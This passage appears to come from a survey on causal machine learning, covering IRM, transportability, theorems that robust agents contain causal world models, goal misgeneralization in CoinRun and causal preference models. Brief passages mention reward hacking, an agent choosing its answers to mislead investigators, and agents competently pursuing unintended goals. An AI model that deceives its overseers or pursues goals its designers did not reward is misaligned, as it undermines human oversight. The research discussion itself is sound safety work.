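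Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The constraint rules out color when the loss rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose color indicates a label of 1 and shape indicates 0. The probability that the label is 1 is then 57% in the first environment and 75% in the second, so no single classifier that uses both features is optimal in both environments. The probability that the label is the one shape indicates, given shape alone, is 75% in each environment.

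This constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimization problem for every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The gradient with respect to w shows whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. A larger λ puts more weight on invariance relative to accuracy.

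### How IRM fails

A combination of unstable features can be stable across the training environments. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and two spurious features each equal the label times some strength, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The strengths are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature's reliability changes between environments, but their sum has strength 3 and noise variance 2 in both, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. If both strengths change sign in a third environment, predictions based on the sum will usually be wrong.

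Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), prove that for a linear model of this kind, IRM is guaranteed to discard the spurious features only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses spurious features can meet the constraint and have a lower risk than the truly invariant one, so IRM selects it. With one environment, every representation meets the constraint.

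*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows another weakness of IRMv1, using environments with two binary features, much like shape and color. Two environments contain enough information to identify the invariant feature, but IRMv1 can still fail to find it, because a predictor can satisfy the relaxed penalty without being invariant.

These results are old, but recent work still makes the optimistic case. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that IRM, with hospitals as environments, identifies anatomy as causal and image resolution as spurious. Scans from different hospitals differ in many ways besides resolution, so by the linear theorem IRM could need data from many hospitals to do this.

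The early experiments were also discouraging. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, compared it with other methods designed to work in new environments, using several image datasets. According to Nastl and Hardt's summary, no method systematically beat well-tuned ordinary training on the pooled data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains only when the spurious correlation was extreme. Even then, the specialized methods did much worse than a model that ignored the spurious feature would have done.

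### Causes against all features on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether a model does better in a new setting if it uses only causal features that experts choose by hand. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as different groups of patients. For each task, they sorted the features using published research. In the diabetes task, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", since diabetes treatment can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning an effect of diabetes.

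Researchers trained about 42,000 models on 16 prediction tasks. In every task, models trained on all features had the best accuracy in new domains, within the margin of error. Models trained only on causal features lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. The one apparent exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model was more stable because it nearly always predicted the majority outcome. In all five tasks where the researchers could test it, adding anti-causal features (those caused by the outcome) to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

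Causal algorithms didn't help. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four similar methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks, and PC in four of 14. PC classified the number of weeks a person worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

Part of the explanation is that the strict causal sets were very small. In two intensive-care tasks, they contained five of 7,491 features. Such a set probably omits direct causes, so the second premise doesn't apply to it. Reddy and colleagues' figures support this reading. They averaged accuracy in new domains over eight datasets, with untuned models:

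| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's loss) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalizes unequal losses) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strict causal sets did much worse than the full feature set, but the broader causal sets matched or slightly beat it under three of the five methods. XGBoost with all features was still the best combination.

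Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of predicting from all features to hidden common causes. State policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. A feature that doesn't cause the target can then help predict it by carrying information about the hidden variable. This explanation is plausible and works in their simulations, but the evidence for it in the real datasets is weak. They infer it from shifts that could also result from a change in how the target depends on its causes. They also estimate how much the environment reveals about the target once the features are known, and get about 2 for seven of the eight datasets. That quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target, so something is wrong with the estimates.

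In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at which features' relations to the target had changed between domains in Nastl and Hardt's data. Many of the largest changes were in features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while many non-causal features barely changed. The researchers conclude that the labels were wrong or that common causes were missing. A third possibility is that race and birthplace affect income differently in different places, in which case the argument that causal features make predictions robust would fail even with correct labels.

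They also ran a simulation in which reversing the effect of the "non-causal" features made the causal predictor win. But those features appear in the equation that generates the target. If that equation is structural, the features are direct causes of the target, and reversing their effect changes the target's mechanism.

### Worst case or average

The theory behind causal predictors is about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt state the guarantee as follows: if the features include all direct causes, the target's mechanism doesn't change, and the new domain results from interventions on the features, then the causal predictor's error is at most

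min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[loss of predictor θ]

where Q ranges over every possible intervention on the features. This is an upper limit that no other predictor can improve on across all interventions. Another predictor may still do far better in the domain that actually turns up, as the one with symptoms did. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and dispute how often its assumptions hold. They also point out that if domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor in one is the best in all, and a model with every feature comes closest to it.

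The other side replies that the benchmarks leave out shifts that make spurious correlations harmful. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in training conditions are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this pattern arises because the datasets lack these harmful shifts. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a dataset is a useful test only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become much noisier in the new domain.

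This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but a benchmark chosen for its reversals can't show how often reversals happen in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering that in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched ordinary benchmarks for groups of examples in which accuracy on the line breaks down, and found some that made sense as categories. Such a search will always find some examples on which the better models do worse, so the finding depends on how meaningful the groups are. If they are meaningful, a model can have good average accuracy and still fail systematically on one kind of patient.

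Other recent results are mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. The version that used only direct causes was accurate, but the version that used all variables did better. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph as a loose guide for building new features from a table. In its developers' own tests, which covered shifts between American states and between 2014 and 2018, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. A method guided by correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three shifts.

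Causal features did better in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). The most robust predictors of whether a language model's answer was correct were internal features that the model used to produce the answer. The second premise is more likely than usual to hold here, because a network's weights stay the same when the prompts change.

### Carrying a result to a new setting

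Someone who knows what differs between two settings can make better predictions than by relying on direct causes alone. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which determines when causal knowledge justifies applying a result from one setting to another.

Suppose a trial in one city finds that a drug raises survival by 30 percentage points in patients under 60 and by 10 in older ones. A fifth of the patients are older, so the average effect is 26 points. In a second city, half of the patients are older. If the cities differ only in age, the effect there is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 points. In symbols, with a star for the second city:

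P*(y given do(x)) = Σ_z P(y given do(x), z) · P*(z)

Now suppose z is a frailty score assigned by nurses, and the cities differ only in how strictly the nurses score. Nurses count a fifth of patients as frail in the first city and half in the second. The average effect in the second city is still 26 points because the patients are alike, but the formula would give 20. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know which mechanism differs to decide whether to use the formula.

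A selection diagram records this knowledge as a causal graph with an extra node, which has arrows to every variable whose mechanism differs between the settings. A prediction of the target from a set of features carries over if those features d-separate the target from the extra node. In the second case, the frailty score is a collider between the patient's true frailty and the extra node, so a prediction that uses the score doesn't carry over.

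Kostin and colleagues give an example with two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in patients with different skin tones, so a predictor for a new population should leave it out. The predictor should use the causes, along with the other symptom if its mechanism is the same in both populations. When there are no hidden common causes and the target's mechanism is stable, the best transportable predictor leaves out only the direct effects of the target whose mechanisms have changed, and anything downstream of those effects. Restricting the predictor to direct causes therefore often throws away useful information. But data from the old setting alone cannot establish which mechanisms will change in the new one.

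A few labelled examples from a new setting can improve predictions there. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression when the analyst has plenty of old data, a little new data and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. Their algorithm trains one predictor on the old data for each set. It then fits a fresh model on half of the new data and discards any predictor that differs from this model by more than chance would explain. If no predictors remain, it returns the fresh model, which limits the harm from bad causal assumptions. Otherwise, it uses the other half of the new data to combine the remaining predictors, repeatedly discarding those that are far from the combination.

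Whether this beats starting afresh depends on how much lower the best candidate's error is than the others'. With m candidates and n new examples, a gap larger than roughly log(m)/n is enough if the old data are plentiful and the features' distribution hasn't changed too much. If the gap is much smaller, no algorithm can reliably pick the best candidate. Larger changes in the mechanisms produce larger gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the new setting is very different from the old one.

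## Whether a robust agent must have learned a causal model

Restricting a predictor to causal features seldom improves its accuracy on real datasets. But a system that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes might need causal knowledge, whether or not its designers intended it. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, falls well short of proving that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, though people often cite it for that claim. A regulator that takes the same action in every situation can satisfy the theorem, and such a regulator hardly needs a model.

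In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a stronger result. They add two nodes to a causal graph: an agent's decision, which can depend on whatever the agent observes, and a utility, the payoff the agent tries to maximize. They then consider local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The rule might set the variable to a constant or add 5 to it. A mixture of local interventions is a random choice among several of them, with known probabilities.

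The theorem concerns tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment and the best decision depends on how likely different states of the environment are. For all such tasks except a set of measure zero, the optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. One exception is a task in which some variable changes only the spread of the payoffs and not their average. That variable has no effect on the optimal decisions, so it can't be inferred from them.

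### Working out a causal model from taxi bookings

Suppose a commuter decides each evening whether to book a taxi for the next morning. Booking gains him $10 if his car fails to start and loses him $10 if it starts, so he should book whenever the chance of failure is above 50%. The car's battery is weak (X = 1) 20% of the time. The car fails to start (Z = 1) 75% of the time with a weak battery and 20% of the time with a good one.

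An investigator wants to find these numbers but can't see the car. She knows the two variables and the commuter's payoffs. She also sees whether he books a taxi after a mechanic tells him what will happen to the car overnight.

- The mechanic promises to fit a good battery, and the commuter doesn't book. The investigator learns that the failure rate f with a good battery is below 50%, but not how far below.
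- The mechanic now promises to fit a good battery with probability q and otherwise to disconnect the starter, so that the car certainly fails. The overall chance of failure is qf + (1 − q). The commuter books when q is low and doesn't when q is high.
- The investigator tries many values of q and finds that his decision flips at q = 0.625. The chance of failure must be 50% there, so f = 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 0.2.
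- With a weak battery, the commuter does book. The mechanic therefore mixes this intervention with a repair that guarantees the car will start. The decision flips at q = ⅔, so ⅔ · f = 0.5 and f is 0.75.

The two failure rates differ, so the battery affects whether the car starts, and because the graph has no cycles, whether the car starts can't also affect the battery. When the mechanic leaves the battery alone and sometimes disconnects the starter, the decision flips at about q = 0.725, which implies an overall failure rate of 31%. Since the car fails 75% of the time with a weak battery and 20% of the time otherwise, the battery must be weak 20% of the time. The investigator now has the whole model, having observed only taxi bookings.

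The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, then to the causes of those. Richens and Everitt assume that the list of variables includes every common cause, but the agent doesn't have to observe every variable on it. They find it surprising that the responses of a single variable, the decision, are enough, since causal discovery methods usually need to measure the responses of many variables to an intervention.

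### Agents that make mistakes

Regret is the difference between the average utility an agent gets and the best it could have got. If the commuter's regret can be as high as 50 cents, he may switch his decision at any chance of failure from 47.5% to 52.5%. The investigator's estimate of the 20% failure rate could then be anything from about 16% to 24%. If his regret can be as high as $1, the range is about 11% to 27%.

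Richens and Everitt prove that this pattern is general. While regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows at most in proportion to it. Their procedure adds an arrow only when the error ranges for two settings of the cause don't overlap, so it may miss weak arrows but never adds a false one. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret for any utility that depends on the same variables. An agent that has learned such a model for one purpose therefore has the information it needs for many others.

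The researchers tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables joined by an arrow. When the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference in average utility between the two decisions, the procedure still identified the arrow's direction correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the researchers did not train these agents. They calculated the optimal decision in each case and replaced it with a random choice whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The simulation therefore checks the procedure but provides no evidence about whether real AI systems adapt this well.

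### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that the decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for booking a taxi, which doesn't change the battery, but not for a robot whose actions change what it will face next. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred, as the commuter knew the mechanic's plan. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that can adapt without this information could also adapt with it, by ignoring it, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. The exception is an agent that collects new data after each shift and retrains. The old and new data together determine the causal model, and the agent may not have known it beforehand. The theorem is therefore most interesting for agents that adapt immediately.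 Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment and who must make good decisions without trial and error.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including those it can't observe. Such mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the variables, and no real system has to cope with anything like that range of shifts. Nastl and Hardt's datasets contained much narrower shifts, so their finding that predictors did best with all features doesn't conflict with the theorem. A system can adapt to the changes it usually encounters without having learned much about causes.

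The theorem is perhaps more useful in reverse. If the training data don't determine the causal graph, no training method can guarantee good decisions under all these shifts. Suppose a classifier learns to infer a disease from a symptom. The training data determine how often the two occur together but, without further assumptions, not which causes which. If doctors then suppress the symptom, the disease will become rarer only if the symptom causes it. The classifier can't allow for this without other information about the causal direction.

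### What "has learned" means

The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations and known shifts into decisions. Richens and Everitt call this policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Anyone who has the policy can work out the answer to any question about associations or interventions that they could answer using the model.

This doesn't mean that the agent stores a causal graph. Suppose the commuter knows nothing about cars and follows a printed table that lists the best decision for every plan the mechanic might announce. The investigator could still recover the failure rates of 20% and 75%, although neither number is in the table and the commuter never thinks about batteries. A neural network can't store such a table for hundreds of variables, so it is reasonable to guess that it represents the mechanisms more compactly, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

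### Agents that act on the world

Robots and game-playing systems do change their environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for such agents. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe and reach all of them, and that the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action is fixed. The agent receives goals made up of successive subgoals, such as reaching a charger and then a door. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. On every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

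The investigator again learns from the point where a choice flips. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70% of attempts. She gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then pick up the cup at most k times in 50 attempts, or press a green button and then pick it up more than k times. Its choice of button shows which outcome is more likely. As she raises k from 0 to 50, a competent robot will switch from green to red at around 35, which is 70% of 50.

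If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt takes two subgoals and the button takes one. For the gripper, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ is 0.1, and at most about 0.09 if δ is 0.5. So even an agent that fails fairly often must encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals.

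Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, the same bound with δ = 0.1 allows an error nearly five times the probability. This matters for safety because accidents are often rare. Short-sighted agents are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals one step away, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

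One experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions and is causal in that respect, but it doesn't reveal the causal relations between variables that change at the same time. Suppose that pressing a kettle's switch usually turns on a small lamp and heats the water. A robot that knows how often each combination occurs can plan well without knowing whether the current reaches the heater through the lamp or reaches the lamp through the heater. But if somebody removes the bulb, the water will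 stay cold in the first case and get hot in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Their theorem therefore doesn't replace the one from 2024, which does establish a full causal graph.

### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions of this predictive result. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows agents to choose at random and requires them to do well only on average over a set of goals. This is more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker. Part of the error bound shrinks as the goals get longer, but the rest never falls below the average regret. If an agent's success rate is on average 4% below the best possible, the bound allows an average error of four percentage points however long the goals are. Nayebi also shows that the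 transition probabilities still don't determine counterfactuals or the causal relations between simultaneous variables.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, provided that δ is below ½. If δ were ½ or more, the agent could toss a coin to choose between the red and green buttons, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that can't fully observe the state of the environment. This result seems too strong, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, and it is hard to see how such an agent could know the probability of moving from one state to another.

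The result depends on how Cifuentes defines the goals. They refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. They also have no deadline, so the agent can press the right button, wander at random and still do as well as possible. It only needs to know the one probability that determines which button is better. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that a time limit might also invalidate it.

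Nayebi does use tests that refer to observations, and reaches a more modest conclusion. If two histories require different predictions, an agent that does well on the tests must distinguish them in its memory. The probabilities that govern the hidden states may remain unknown, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. This result seems the more relevant of the two for real systems, which usually observe only part of their environment.

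### Extracting the model for safety

Several proposals for safer AI require an accurate model of the world, for example to check the consequences of a plan before a system carries it out. Formal definitions of harm, deception and intent also rely on causal models. People often don't have such models, especially in areas where AI systems already outperform them. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract the missing model from a sufficiently robust agent and inspect it. Richens and colleagues add that their method needs only the agent's choices, so it works without access to the network's weights. The extracted model also becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is when problems such as reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend) become more serious.

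One difficulty is the number of questions the procedure requires. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and to estimate each one the investigator needs a separate goal for every value of k. With 1,000 states and the same five actions, there are five million. Someone must also define the states or variables before the procedure can start. For raw data such as images or text, how to define them is the unsolved problem of causal representation learning.

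The procedures also assume that the investigator knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the commuter hates being late, so a taxi is worth $20 to him when the car fails. He books whenever the chance of failure is above one in three, and in the good-battery test his decision flips at about q = 0.83. An investigator who still thinks the taxi is worth $10 will conclude that the car fails 40% of the time with a good battery, double the true rate. This is a serious limitation, because safety researchers often want to inspect an AI system because they are unsure of its goals. An agent that chose its answers to mislead the investigator would cause the same kind of error.

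### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

To extract a causal model, the investigator has to see how the agent responds to shifts. Often people have records of its behaviour only in ordinary conditions but want to know what it will do in new ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much people can infer from such records. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model and chooses the best decision according to that model, and that the model is right about the effects of each decision in the training environment.

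The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of them recover with A, and half recover with B. Among the others, a third recover with either treatment. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

Treatment A was never worse than B in training, but an observer can't predict whether the AI will choose it without knowing which internal model the AI has learned. Two models fit the training data equally well. One predicts that 80% of patients will now recover with A and 20% with B, while the other predicts 40% with A and 80% with B. Their predictions differ for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure used to be unhealthy, because the data don't show how these patients respond to treatment once their blood pressure is healthy.

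In this example, an observer can be sure that the AI won't choose B only if

P(healthy and recovers, given A) + P(healthy and doesn't recover, given B) > 1

Here "healthy" refers to blood pressure in training. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out B. Suppose instead that 90% of patients with healthy blood pressure recovered with A and 30% with B. The observer could then rule out B if more than 62.5% of all patients had healthy blood pressure in training. Behaviour is easier to predict when the new circumstances were common in training. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition is exact, so a better analysis of the same data can't rule out any more decisions. They also show that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how fair or harmful an AI believes its decisions to be.

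These limits are consistent with the extraction theorems, which rely on choices under shifts that an observer of ordinary behaviour never sees. One could describe a shift to an AI system and ask what it would do. This might reveal a good deal, but only if its answer matches what it would actually do under that shift.

### Whether prediction at scale is enough

None of these theorems shows that a particular training method will produce a robust agent. Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued in a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, that pretraining ever larger networks to predict existing data may not produce one. Causal confusion means relying on something that merely correlates with the right cue, which researchers had already found in systems that imitate experts. Such a correlation can be good enough for prediction but fail when somebody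 uses the predictor to choose actions. In the drug example, a network that predicted the hospital records perfectly would associate the drug with better survival, although giving it to everyone would lower the survival rate.

One reply is that pretraining text contains more than observational data. It includes reports of clinical trials, accounts of what happened when a programmer changed a line of code, and many statements about causes. A network that had learned from a trial of the drug could predict the harm. Another reply is that a large and varied dataset contains many situations in which a given spurious correlation fails, so a network that relies on the correlation will make more errors in training. Developers can also follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and learns from the results.

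The 2024 theorem partly supports both sides. Training across many environments favors agents with a causal model, because no agent can do well under all the shifts without one. But Richens and Everitt point out that this incentive doesn't help if the training data don't determine the model. Causal confusion therefore seems a weak argument for a general limit on scaling. It is more convincing for specific causal questions that nobody has tested by experiment or written about, and that the system can't investigate for itself.

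## Learning causal representations of human preferences

AI systems usually learn what people want from their choices, ratings or demonstrations. This data may not show which features of an outcome people value and which merely occur alongside the valued ones. If a system confuses the two, the mistake becomes visible only when they stop occurring together, and by then the system may already be in use.

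### An agent that runs past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

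"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The paper argues that this is potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

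The problem is hard to see from the agent's score alone, because an agent on its way to the end of the level often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

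Langosco and colleagues also tested which goal the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have got it wrong.

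In a game where an agent had to find a coin, goal misgeneralization became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Moving the coin is an intervention that separates it from the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese near one corner, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. It is therefore hard to predict how much variation an agent needs.

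In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training levels gave it no reason to favor either color or shape, so its preference for color came from the network's built-in biases.

### A driver's brake light

Systems that imitate people can make a similar mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees only the road. Braking usually lasts a while, so the light predicts well whether the driver will be braking a moment later. The first network learns to brake only when the light is on, so it fails to start braking when a pedestrian appears. The second network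 has less information but drives better. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the same example as a case of hidden confounding, in which the hazard causes both the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The networks predicted the expert's actions accurately on new recordings, but when they controlled the game themselves, they either needed many more demonstrations to do well or never did well.

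The proposed remedy is to work out which features cause the expert's actions. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The researchers trained one network to imitate the expert using any of these sets, by hiding a random selection of features at each step. They let the network act with different sets, recorded the scores, and used linear regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the score. In the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes after tens of trial runs.

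The method works best if each input is a separate variable. When the researchers rotated the inputs of one task, so that each one blended several variables, it performed worse. For the games, they first had to extract variables from the images with a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that Locatello and colleagues had found unreliable for this purpose. This worked in Pong, where the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the method only in fairly simple, synthetic settings.

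The trial runs also relied on the game's score to identify the right set of features. A system trying to learn what people want has no such score, but it can ask people instead. The researchers tested a version that asked the expert what to do in situations where the candidate sets led to different actions. This helped in the two control tasks but not in the Atari games.

### A causal model of preferences alone

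PabloAMC proposed a causal model of human preferences in 2021 and later developed the idea as a response to goal misgeneralization. He suggests using causal representation learning only for the part of a system that represents what people want, where mistakes matter most, rather than replacing deep learning with causal models.

He expects several advantages. The system could ask for demonstrations in settings that separate features that usually occur together. In CoinRun, for example, it might ask a person to play a level with the coin in the middle. A structural causal model can also represent uncertainty explicitly, through its noise terms and hidden common causes. When the setting changes, the system could keep the mechanisms that still hold and relearn the others from a few new examples.

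The first experiments would use small grid worlds in which everything except the person's preferences is observable. PabloAMC also wants researchers to work out when preferences can't be identified, so that designers can take precautions.

He cautions that the methods are immature and that causal discovery is hard even when the variables are known. He also worries that better causal models might advance AI capabilities more than safety. The proposal assumes that human preferences have a causal structure consistent enough to learn, which he admits is a large assumption.

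His most important reservation is that a system can learn what people want without pursuing it. In CoinRun, for example, the reward was correct because the agent earned points only for the coin, but the agent still learned to pursue something else. A perfect model of human preferences would have produced the same reward in the same training levels, and so the same agent. Such a model would help only if the designers also used it to reward the agent in more varied levels, or to choose its actions directly.

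One commenter on an earlier version thought the term "causal representation learning" was too vague because it covers several largely unrelated problems, and warned that machine learning researchers were often reinventing classical causal inference badly. The commenter also objected that no statistical method can predict what will happen in situations it has no data on.

PabloAMC replied that he had in mind transportability, the theory of when a result carries over to a new setting. This answers only part of the objection. In the drug trial example, an analyst could predict the average effect in a city with more older patients because the trial had included some older patients. If it had included none, no formula could have supplied the drug's effect on them. Similarly, a causal model might predict people's choices when familiar considerations occur in new proportions, but not how much they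 value something that has never varied independently.

### Two features that always coincide

Suppose people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot. In the training data, every accurate answer is long and every inaccurate answer is short. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

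Let a be the value of accuracy and b the value of length, so an accurate long answer has reward a + b and an inaccurate short one has reward 0. If people prefer the accurate long answer 88% of the time, then a + b = 2. The data determine only this sum, and more comparisons of the same kind, however many, would only make the estimate of it more precise.

Now an editor shortens some accurate answers without making them less accurate, and people compare the original with the shortened version. This is an intervention on length alone. The possible values of a and b that agreed before now make different predictions:

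| Value of accuracy (a) | Value of length (b) | Prefer accurate long answer to inaccurate short one | Prefer original to shortened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

If 62% prefer the original, b is 0.5 and a is therefore 1.5. This one intervention shows how much people value each feature. Predictions about long inaccurate answers still depend on people valuing length as much in a wrong answer as in a right one, which another edit could test.

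Causal representation learning still needs the intervention. If accuracy and length never vary separately, the data give a method no basis for representing them as two variables. A designer could assume that b is 0 because she believes nobody wants length for its own sake. The model would then give length no weight, but only because of her assumption, which would be wrong in this example.

Langosco and colleagues relate goal misgeneralization to a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Amin and Singh, whom they cite, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in the inferred reward. Some rewards differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, such as scale. Others lead to the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but to different behaviour elsewhere. The second kind of ambiguity is the dangerous one, but observing behaviour in new situations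 can resolve it.

### When features are correlated but separable

In real data, features rarely coincide perfectly. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar list assumptions under which a reward model can predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared. Three of them matter most here:

- **Latent sufficiency:** a limited set of features captures everything about a prompt and answer that affects the reward.
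- **Latent positivity:** every combination of these features has some chance of occurring.
- **No confounding:** which answers a person sees is unrelated to what that person prefers.

Under these assumptions, people's average preference between two new answers is the same as between earlier answers with the same features. The example of accuracy and length violates latent positivity. When features are strongly correlated, the assumption may hold, but few comparisons show which feature matters. If the features are Gaussian, the share of pairs in which one answer is better on the first feature and the other answer is better on the second is

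½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the differences in the two features. This share is 50% for uncorrelated features but only 14% for a correlation of 0.9.

The researchers tested the effect on a dataset of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preferences from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then trained reward models, without showing them the scores, on 15,000 pairs of answers at each of four correlations. The table gives the models' accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs in which the two features favored different answers.

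| Correlation in training | Same correlation | Features favor different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

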